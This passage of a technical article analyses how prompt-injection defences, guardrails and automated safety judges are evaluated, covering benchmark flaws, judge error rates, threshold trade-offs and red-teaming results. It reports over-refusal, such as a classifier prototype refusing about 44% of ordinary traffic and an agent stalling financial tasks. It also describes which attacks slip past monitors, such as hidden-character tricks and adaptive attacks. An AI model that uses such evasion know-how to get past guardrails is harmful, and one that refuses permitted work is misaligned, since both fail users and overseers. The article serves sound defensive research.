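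Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a more serious fault in another test, Agent Security Bench. Its software added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from the test itself.

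### Why a weak agent looks safe

A check of the final state gives the same score to an agent that resists an attack and one that falls for it but can't complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest this is because weaker models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works.

Counting attempts as well as completed attacks helps separate agents that resist an attack from agents that try to carry it out and fail. *Render Before Reading* (2026) does this with a strict score and a relaxed one. If an agent tries to send money to the attacker but enters the wrong account number, the attack fails under the strict score and succeeds under the relaxed one. A large gap between the scores means the agent's mistakes are preventing harm, and a better model might not make them.

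An agent can also look safe because it is reluctant to act. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions, but it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers therefore used instructions telling it that it had enough information to act.

The extreme case is CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program and strictly controls which data can flow where. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with every model tested on AgentDyn, a newer set of tasks that require agents to change their plans. CaMeL would rank first on attack success alone, even though it completed none of the users' tasks.

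*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that testers using AgentDojo can check whether an agent can complete each attack goal by giving it the goal as an ordinary user request. Suppose an agent completes 40% of the goals when the user asks and 10% when an attacker plants them. The 10% attack success rate is less reassuring because the agent could have completed only about 40% anyway. If it completes none when the user asks, testers learn almost nothing about its resistance. This check is imperfect because a capable agent may also refuse a harmful goal from the user.

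### Newer tests

AgentDojo is still in use, but newer tests address some of its weaknesses. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. AgentDojo's environments also contain few helpful instructions from third parties. A defence can therefore do well by making the agent stick to its first plan or ignore all third-party instructions.

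AgentDyn penalises both shortcuts. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to adapt and includes at least one helpful instruction, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Detectors such as ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced utility to nearly zero because they could not tell the helpful instructions from attacks.

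In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) convert existing tests of agents' abilities in personal assistance, customer service and command-line work into injection tests. Their software also takes into account who wrote the planted text. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications in a CV, so an agent that believes the description has not fallen for an injection, even if the description is false. A CV that tells the agent to hire the applicant is an attack, because applicants don't make hiring decisions. Without this distinction, a test would count some ordinary false information as prompt injection.

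MetaPI uses fixed checks where it can, such as whether the agent called a certain tool with certain arguments. A language model judges the run when success depends on meaning, for example when an email might reveal a secret in different words.

Models still differ widely in these newer environments. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks in long office tasks, attack success ranges from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

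### People and models as judges

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five injection benchmarks rely mainly on fixed checks, and criticises the checks' yes-or-no verdicts as coarse. The alternative is to have a person or a language model read the run.

People can apply a policy to unusual cases, but they are slow. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the researchers labelled 2,370 chatbot answers and an outside service labelled another 4,272. The service's labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and when the researchers checked 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The labels still covered only a fraction of the output, because one of the attacks can make as many as 10,000 attempts per request.

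Language models can read far more, but an attack that takes control of the agent might also take control of a model that reads the log. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks partly for this reason.

The judge's instructions also affect its decisions. Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry's language model on its own. With a carefully tuned prompt, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and 2.0% of legitimate runs, compared with 75.5% and 18.0% with a basic prompt. The model was deciding whether to allow an action, but scoring a finished run requires similar judgement.

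*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with human labels on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Using several judges did not fix this, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result therefore shows how badly automated judges do on difficult cases, not that they get half of all runs wrong. Attackers do produce many difficult cases, however.

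### How judge errors change the measured rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let *t* be the true attack success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes (its true-positive rate), and *f* the share of failures that it labels as successes (its false-positive rate).

Real successes make up a share *t* of all runs, and the judge correctly records *s* × *t*. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *t*, and the judge wrongly adds *f* × (1 − *t*). The measured rate is the sum:

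Measured rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose attacks really succeed in 0.5% of 100,000 runs, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Runs | Recorded as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 475 |
| Failed attacks | 99,500 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,470 |

The measured rate is 1.47%, nearly three times the true rate, and 68% of the recorded successes are judge errors. Both of the judge's error rates are low, but there are 199 failed attacks for every successful one, so even a small error rate on the failures produces more false successes than there are real ones. With this judge, the measured rate cannot fall below about 1%, even if the agent resists every attack.

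Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

True rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (1.47% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), or 0.5%. The correction works only if *s* and *f* were measured on runs like the ones being scored. It also becomes unreliable when successes are rare. If the tester estimates *f* at 0.5% when it is really 1%, the corrected rate is 1.03%, about twice the true rate. If the tester estimates it at 1.5%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a tester would need people to check about 9,500 failed attacks.

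When *s* and *f* are close, the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures, and the correction divides by a very small number, which greatly magnifies random error in the measured rate. When they are equal, the judge provides no information and no correction is possible.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. In the example, this gives 1.47% × 32.3%, or 0.475%. The result is slightly too low because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. The correction can still change which attack looks best. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that tries many variations of a request had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards, because every extra attempt had given the judge another chance to record a false success.

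When successes are rare, it is often better for people to read every run the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,470 runs instead of 100,000 and remove all 995 false successes. They would also need to read a sample of the other runs, because the judge missed 25 real successes.

### Automated judges on adversarial cases

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, measured both error rates for seven automated judges. They collected 35,508 answers from four language models to Chinese prompts that use 21 techniques for disguising a harmful request. Excluding disputed answers, about 20% were unsafe according to their reference labels. The last column below uses the formula to estimate the unsafe rate each judge would have reported.

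| Judge | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24% |
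| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% |

The same answers could therefore be rated unsafe 7% or 64% of the time, depending on the judge. YuFeng-XGuard's estimate is close to the true rate only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It misses more than a third of the unsafe answers, and 44% of the answers it flags are safe. On a safer model, it would have fewer unsafe answers to miss, so it would overestimate the rate by more.

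The judges also missed the attacks that worked best. One technique hides the harmful content in the first characters of successive pieces of text, and 91% of the answers to it were unsafe. The best of the seven judges caught only 26% of these unsafe answers. Even if it had wrongly flagged every safe answer too, it would have reported an attack success rate of only 33%. A developer relying on this judge could mistake one of the most effective attacks for a fairly weak one.

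Some of the disagreement may come from differences in policy. In one example, a user asks a model to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. The reference label for the accurate translation is "unsafe", because the policy covers harmful content that a model merely reproduces. YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, which would be correct under many other policies.

The reference labels also depend partly on language models. Three models labelled every answer, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and experts checked samples. The study covers single answers in Chinese, not logs of agents using tools, so its error rates can't be applied directly to agent tests.

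### Why each tested system needs its own error rates

If a judge has the same error rates for two systems, it will still rank them correctly on average, but the measured difference between them will be only *s* − *f* times the true one. With YuFeng-XGuard's rates, a true difference of ten percentage points would be measured as about five.

The ranking itself can be wrong if the error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Working backwards from these figures gives the judge's error rates:

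| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its runs as successful attacks. Publishing the judge's accuracy for each system would not reveal this, so a tester needs to publish how often the judge marks failed attacks as successful and how often it marks successful attacks as failed, for each system.

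Judges' error rates do vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model. Yang, Huang and colleagues break down their judges' errors by subject and attack technique but not by tested model, so readers can't tell whether error rates differed among the four models.

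The same problem can arise when a tester compares one agent with and without a guardrail. The guardrail changes the log, for example by adding error messages and repeated attempts, which may make the runs easier or harder to judge. The tester should therefore have people label a sample of runs from each version, including runs that the judge marked as failed attacks. Without labels for those failed attacks, the tester cannot estimate how many successful attacks the judge missed.

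## The trade-off between block rate and false-positive rate

Many guardrails score each case for how suspicious it looks and block it if the score reaches a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, so one guardrail can have many pairs of block rate and false-positive rate, called operating points.

### How a threshold traces a curve

Suppose a detector scores ten violations and ten legitimate requests from 0 to 1:

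- **Violations:** 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.58, 0.45, 0.20
- **Legitimate requests:** 0.83, 0.62, 0.51, 0.38, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.03

One legitimate request scores 0.83, which is higher than six of the violations, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Four possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Block rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
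| 0.85 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 80% |

The ROC curve plots the block rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, from 0% on both to 100% on both. Lowering the threshold can only add blocks, so neither rate falls. A detector that guessed at random would have equal rates at every threshold, so its curve would be the diagonal. A better detector has a higher curve, and a perfect one reaches a 100% block rate with no false positives.

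### Why the area under the curve can mislead

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request. In the example, the violation scores higher in 86 of the 100 possible pairs, so the area is 0.86. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The area gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, although nobody would use most of them. Suppose an agent is only usable if its guardrail blocks at most 0.1% of legitimate tool calls. That range can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Now take two invented detectors:

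- Detector A blocks 60% of violations with no false positives. After that, its curve is a straight line to 100% on both rates. Its area is 0.80.
- Detector B's block rate climbs in a straight line from 0% to 95% as its false-positive rate goes from 0% to 10%, and then in another straight line to 100% on both. Its area is about 0.93.

Detector B has the larger area under the ROC curve, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it blocks only about 1% of violations, while detector A blocks 60%. The block rate at the highest false-positive rate the application can tolerate is therefore a more useful measure than the area. Measuring it requires a large set of legitimate cases, since at a rate of 0.1% even 10,000 cases would produce only about ten false positives.

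### Choosing an operating point by cost

The curve shows which operating points are available but not which is best. That depends on how common violations are and how much each kind of error costs:

Expected cost per case = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × cost of a false block

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so that the false-positive rate rises by Δ*F* and the block rate by Δ*B*. The new false blocks cost (1 − base rate) × Δ*F* × cost of a false block. The newly stopped violations save base rate × Δ*B* × cost of a miss. The change is worth making as long as the saving is larger, which means:

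Δ*B* / Δ*F* > [(1 − base rate) × cost of a false block] / [base rate × cost of a miss]

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. This slope usually falls as the false-positive rate rises, so the best operating point is where it equals the right side.

Say that one request in 100 is a violation, a miss costs $200 and a false block costs $4. The critical slope is (0.99 × 4) / (0.01 × 200), or 1.98. In the example above, moving from a threshold of 0.85 to 0.70 raises the block rate by 30 points and the false-positive rate by 10, a slope of 3, so it pays. Moving on to 0.40 adds 20 points to each, a slope of 1, so it doesn't. The costs per 1,000 requests confirm this:

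| Threshold | Violations missed | False blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6 | 0 | $1,200 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 99 | $996 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 297 | $1,388 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 792 | $3,168 |

If only one request in 1,000 is a violation, the critical slope rises to about 20 and the best of the four thresholds is 0.85, even though it misses 60% of violations. If a miss at that violation rate costs $10,000 instead of $200, the slope falls to 0.4 and the best threshold is 0.40. A company might therefore want a much lower threshold for payments than for calendar lookups, even with the same detector.

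Few organisations know accurately how bad a miss is compared with a false block, or what the base rate is, and the base rate can change if attackers notice that a guardrail has become easier to pass. The rule can still be used in reverse, to work out from someone's choice of threshold how they weigh the two errors. Someone who prefers a threshold of 0.85 to one of 0.70 when one request in 100 is a violation is acting as if a miss is at most 33 times as bad as a false block.

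### Differences between models and changes within one

If stricter models were always safer, those that refuse more harmless prompts would comply with fewer harmful ones. As mentioned earlier, Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship in their May 2026 audit of 21 open models. On OR-Bench, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 is no linear relationship. Four of the models give an idea of the spread:

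| Model | Toxic prompts with a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Qwen refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama and was no more likely to give a harmful answer. Airavata refused more harmless prompts than either model and was more likely to give harmful answers.

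The audit tested each model at only one operating point, so it can't show how a model's error rates would change if its developer made it stricter. A correlation across models mixes two effects, because worse models make more errors of both kinds, while stricter models make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. These effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even if every model has a steep trade-off.

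The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata. Recalculating it from the published rates without that model gives about −0.4, a moderate trade-off, although with so few models this could still be due to chance. Measurement error probably also weakens the measured correlation, because random errors in either rate pull it towards zero. The audit's two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356).

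To see the trade-off within a model, one has to hold the model fixed and change its strictness. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, did this with 11 models acting as email agents. Each agent had to decide whether to follow the link in an email or block it. The test set had 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all written by a language model, and Litvak varied the agent's standing instructions. These are the averages across the 11 models:

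| Instructions | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal task description | 43% | 23% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Be helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The first three rows look like points on one curve, where fewer false positives come with more misses. "Trust the context" and "be helpful" do worse than the balanced instructions on both rates, and "put efficiency first" does worse than the minimal description on both. Instructions can therefore move a model along its curve or raise both error rates. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 97% depending on the instructions.

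### Guardrails compared on both rates

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. None had both a miss rate and a false-positive rate near zero.

| Guardrail | Block rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 8.2% |
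| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 34.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 44.8% | 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 4.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The table shows both patterns from the previous section. Four guardrails (the two Granite Guardians, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Nemotron) each have a lower block rate and a higher false-positive rate than at least one other guardrail. Among the remaining six, a lower false-positive rate always comes with a lower block rate. The community version of LlamaGuard has the lowest of both and blocks almost nothing.

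Young also reports that smaller guardrails beat larger ones from the same family, with accuracy of 62.4% for ShieldGemma-2B and 54.7% for ShieldGemma-9B. This may just be a difference in strictness, because the larger model blocked less of everything, and blocking more tends to raise accuracy on a test where 65% of the prompts are harmful. Deciding which model is better would require each model's curve of block rate against false-positive rate.

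The guardrails did much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Young suspects that the developers trained their guardrails on the public prompts or similar ones.

A drop of 57 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 145 prompts. But the two accuracy figures measure different things, because all but ten of the new prompts are labelled harmful. A guardrail that blocked everything would be 93% accurate on them. This mix favours Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which wrongly blocked a third of harmless prompts. It lost only 6.5 points, and Young suggests it for use against new attacks. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One prompt labelled harmful asks how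 an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, which many policies would allow. Part of the drop may therefore come from guardrails correctly allowing harmless requests.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested whether guardrails can screen all three kinds of text. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four reasoning models and kept 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response. Three other language models labelled every text by majority vote. Of the 18 guardrails tested, these had the best balance of errors:

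| Text | Guardrail | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final responses | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the guardrails did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had far more false positives than misses, while the reverse was true of WildGuard, LlamaGuard-4 and several others.

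Even the best of these rates seem too high for an agent that needs a guardrail's approval at every step. They also depend on the test. In the study of automated judges described earlier, which used only prompts that disguised a harmful request, YuFeng-XGuard caught only 63.5% of unsafe answers, compared with 89.4% in TRACE, while flagging a similar share of safe ones (12.4%). An operating point describes how a guardrail performs on a particular set of cases, so points from different tests do not belong on the same curve.

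### Moving the whole curve

Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector, because changing the threshold only trades one kind for the other. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers improved in this way. They screen chats for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rather than monitoring agents' actions, but their thresholds work the same way.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from written lists of allowed and forbidden content. They made their first prototype very strict. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts to break it, no participant found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

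An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also let through fewer attacks from a sample of the participants' attempts than the prototype, whose attack success rate was 0.5%. Raising the prototype's threshold could have reduced its refusals, but it would have let through at least as many attacks as before. The improvement therefore required a better trade-off curve. Sharma and colleagues had greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, made the training examples more varied and reset the thresholds. However, the participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype and might have found other weaknesses in its successor.

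Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The system with this version blocked over 95% of a set of attacks that differed from the training examples, compared with 14% for the model alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. Most of the classifiers were set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so the comparison nearly holds the false-positive rate fixed. The paper counts an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

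| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems had lower vulnerability and refusal rates than the previous generation. Much of the gain came from judging each answer together with its prompt. The production version also uses signals from inside the guarded model, which catch some attacks that a separate classifier misses. It refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage version, so part of its lower vulnerability rate may come from being stricter.

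The number of vulnerabilities is small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence of a lower rate is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. The bounties, the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests.

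Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in the previous generation to 0.05%, according to a table in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. They present the 0.05% rate as a large improvement on the 0.38% published in 2025, but the 0.073% is a fairer baseline.

### Single-number summaries

It is tempting to combine the two rates into one score. Three such scores are common or new in this field:

- **F1** = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), using the counts from the outcome table. This is the average of precision and block rate that penalises a low value of either.
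- **Block rate minus false-positive rate**, which is zero for a guardrail that guesses at random.
- **Safetility**, which Litvak proposed for email agents. It equals block rate² × 1 / (1 + (false-positive rate / 10%)^5).

The second factor in Safetility falls from close to 1 at low false-positive rates to one half at 10% and about 0.03 at 20%. An agent that blocks 90% of phishing emails scores 79% if its false-positive rate is 5%, but only 2.5% if its false-positive rate is 20%. Litvak considers 4 of the 110 combinations of model and instructions attractive by this measure.

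Applied to four of Young's guardrails, the three scores give different rankings. The last row adds an imaginary guardrail that blocks every prompt.

| Guardrail | F1 | Block rate minus false-positive rate | Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88% | 73 points | 44.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 85% | 70 points | 44.4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84% | 65 points | 17.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 61% | 39 points | 19.0% |
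| Blocks everything | 79% | 0 points | 0.0% |

F1 would rank the useless guardrail fourth among Young's ten, ahead of seven real ones. F1 ignores harmless cases that a guardrail correctly allows, and it depends on how many violations the test contains. The same problem appeared in TRACE. On prompts disguised in one way, two sizes of ShieldGemma had exactly the F1 scores that flagging every text would produce. On the models' reasoning, both scored 55%, while YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guardrail on reasoning overall, scored 39%.

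Subtracting the false-positive rate from the block rate avoids this problem, but it treats a percentage point of each as equally important. Under the cost rule, this means a critical slope of 1. If one request in 1,000 is a violation, the score weights the two errors correctly only when a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false block. A miss may be that harmful when it lets through a large bank transfer, but hardly when it lets through a misdirected calendar invitation.

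Safetility penalises high false-positive rates severely, but differences between low rates barely change the score. A block rate of 92% with 5% false positives scores 82%, while a block rate of 90% with 0.1% false positives scores 81%. Few users would accept fifty times as many false blocks to raise the block rate by two percentage points. Litvak recommends a false-positive limit other than 10% where the consequences of errors differ, and an agent that makes many tool calls per task would need a far lower one. Because the penalty for high false-positive rates is so steep, Safetility also ranks Granite-Guardian-3.3 below ShieldGemma-2B, even though ShieldGemma-2B blocks far fewer harmful prompts.

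### Fixing one rate and improving the other

A clearer method is to set a limit on one rate and optimize the other within that limit. To choose thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that blocked the most attacks while meeting three limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and by at most 5 on the deliberately difficult prompts of OR-Bench. The limits are open to dispute, but they are easy to see, whereas readers have to work out a combined score's exchange rate from its formula.

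An operator who worries more about attacks can limit the miss rate instead. A low miss rate in a test may be luck, however, especially if the operator tried many settings and kept the best. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, published in November, offer a statistical guarantee. Their guardrails are general language models that answer only "block" or "allow", so there is no score and no threshold to adjust. The operator can only change the model's instructions. The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

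1. Use one set of labelled cases to write 20 candidate versions of the instructions.
2. Run every candidate on a second set and calculate an upper confidence limit for its miss rate. The calculation is stricter than usual to allow for the 20 tries.
3. Discard every candidate whose upper limit is above the maximum miss rate that the operator will accept.
4. Choose the remaining candidate that allows the most legitimate cases. If none remains, certify nothing.

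The second method, CRISP, rewrites the instructions after each test to block attacks they missed or allow legitimate cases they blocked. It limits how much information from the second set the rewriting can use, because fitting the instructions to those cases would invalidate the guarantee.

Jawad and colleagues set the method to fail at most 10% of the time, meaning that if many operators followed it with different random samples, at most one in ten would choose instructions that break the limit. A low limit requires many test attacks. With 20 candidates, a candidate that misses no attacks needs 51 tests for a limit of 10%, 528 for 1% and about 5,300 for 0.1%. Every miss raises the number needed.

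The researchers used limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. These are CRISP's results for two models on unused cases from BIPIA, a set of texts with and without hidden injections:

| Maximum miss rate | GPT-4o-mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o-mini: false positives | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4-mini: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 42% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
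| 30% | 20% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

Every certified version stayed within its limit on missed attacks. The strictest limit led to many false positives, and CRISP missed far fewer attacks than that limit allowed. For GPT-4o-mini, the simpler method did better than CRISP at the 10% limit, missing 6% of attacks with 16% false positives. However, it could not certify any version in 4 of the 12 settings tested, while CRISP could in all 12. The trained detector PIGuard missed 15% of attacks and had 14% false positives, with no guarantee on its miss rate.

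### What the guarantee assumes

The certificate holds only if future attacks come from the same mix as those in the certification set, the labels are correct, and the model behind the guardrail stays the same. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the attacks, the users or the model can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt.

An adaptive attacker deliberately violates the first assumption. Suppose a guardrail stops every attack except one type, which makes up 5% of the certification set. Its miss rate is 5%, and with enough data the operator can correctly certify that it is below 10%. An attacker who discovers this type will use only that, so the miss rate against that attacker is 100%. The certified bound applies to the average over the attacks in the certification set, which the attacker did not choose.

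In Litvak's experiment, one set of instructions told the email agents to rely mainly on a single consistency check. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of phishing emails at a false-positive rate of 3.8%, an excellent operating point. But it blocked only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails designed to pass the check. In most of the misses that Litvak examined, the models had followed their instructions correctly and cited the check as a reason to trust the email.

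The false-positive rate was just as fragile. The check gave the right answer for 98.4% of the legitimate test emails. But many ordinary messages fail the check, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of 100 other legitimate emails that did. A certificate based on the original emails would have been valid for them but badly wrong for an office with different email.

Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails against a more persistent attacker, who could try up to 100 variations of each attack and needed only one to get through. Two sets of instructions from ordinary optimisation methods, which set no limit on misses, eventually let through 80% of the attacks. CRISP's strictest version let through at most 7%. With its 2% miss rate, 87% of attacks would have got through if the 100 tries were independent. However, this version also wrongly blocked 42% of legitimate texts, and the attacker did not learn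 from the guardrail's decisions. An operator who wants to rely on a certified limit would need to repeat the certification regularly, with new attacks written against the current guardrail.

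## From test percentages to expected events in use

A guardrail's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of real activity that violates policy. Most tests contain a far higher share of violations than ordinary use does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the eleven varied that share to see how precision would change.

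A detector's precision can be much lower in use than in a test if failures are rarer in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and the detectors' precision was 97% to 99%. One detector catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs. At those rates, its precision would fall to 25% if one run in 20 failed, and to 6% if one in 100 did.

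### Deriving precision from the two rates

Suppose an agent takes *N* actions, of which a share *b* (the base rate) are violations. The guardrail has block rate *B* and false-positive rate *F*.

- Correct blocks = *N* × *b* × *B*
- False blocks = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F*

In the formula for precision, *N* cancels out:

Precision = *bB* / (*bB* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Dividing the correct blocks by the false ones makes the two influences easier to see:

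Correct blocks per false block = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*B* / *F*]

A test of the guardrail measures only the second factor, *B*/*F*. For example, a hypothetical guardrail with a block rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% has a *B*/*F* of 190. In a test where half the actions are violations, it makes 190 correct blocks for each false one. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, it makes about 0.19 correct blocks for each false one (190/999), so its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 16%.

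Raising the block rate from 95% to 100% increases the ratio of correct blocks to false ones by only about a twentieth, while halving the false-positive rate doubles it. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

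The false-positive rate in the formula also has to be measured on harmless runs similar to those expected in use. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision (the share of flagged runs that are attacks) would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

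### StepShield: whether an alarm is right, and whether it is in time

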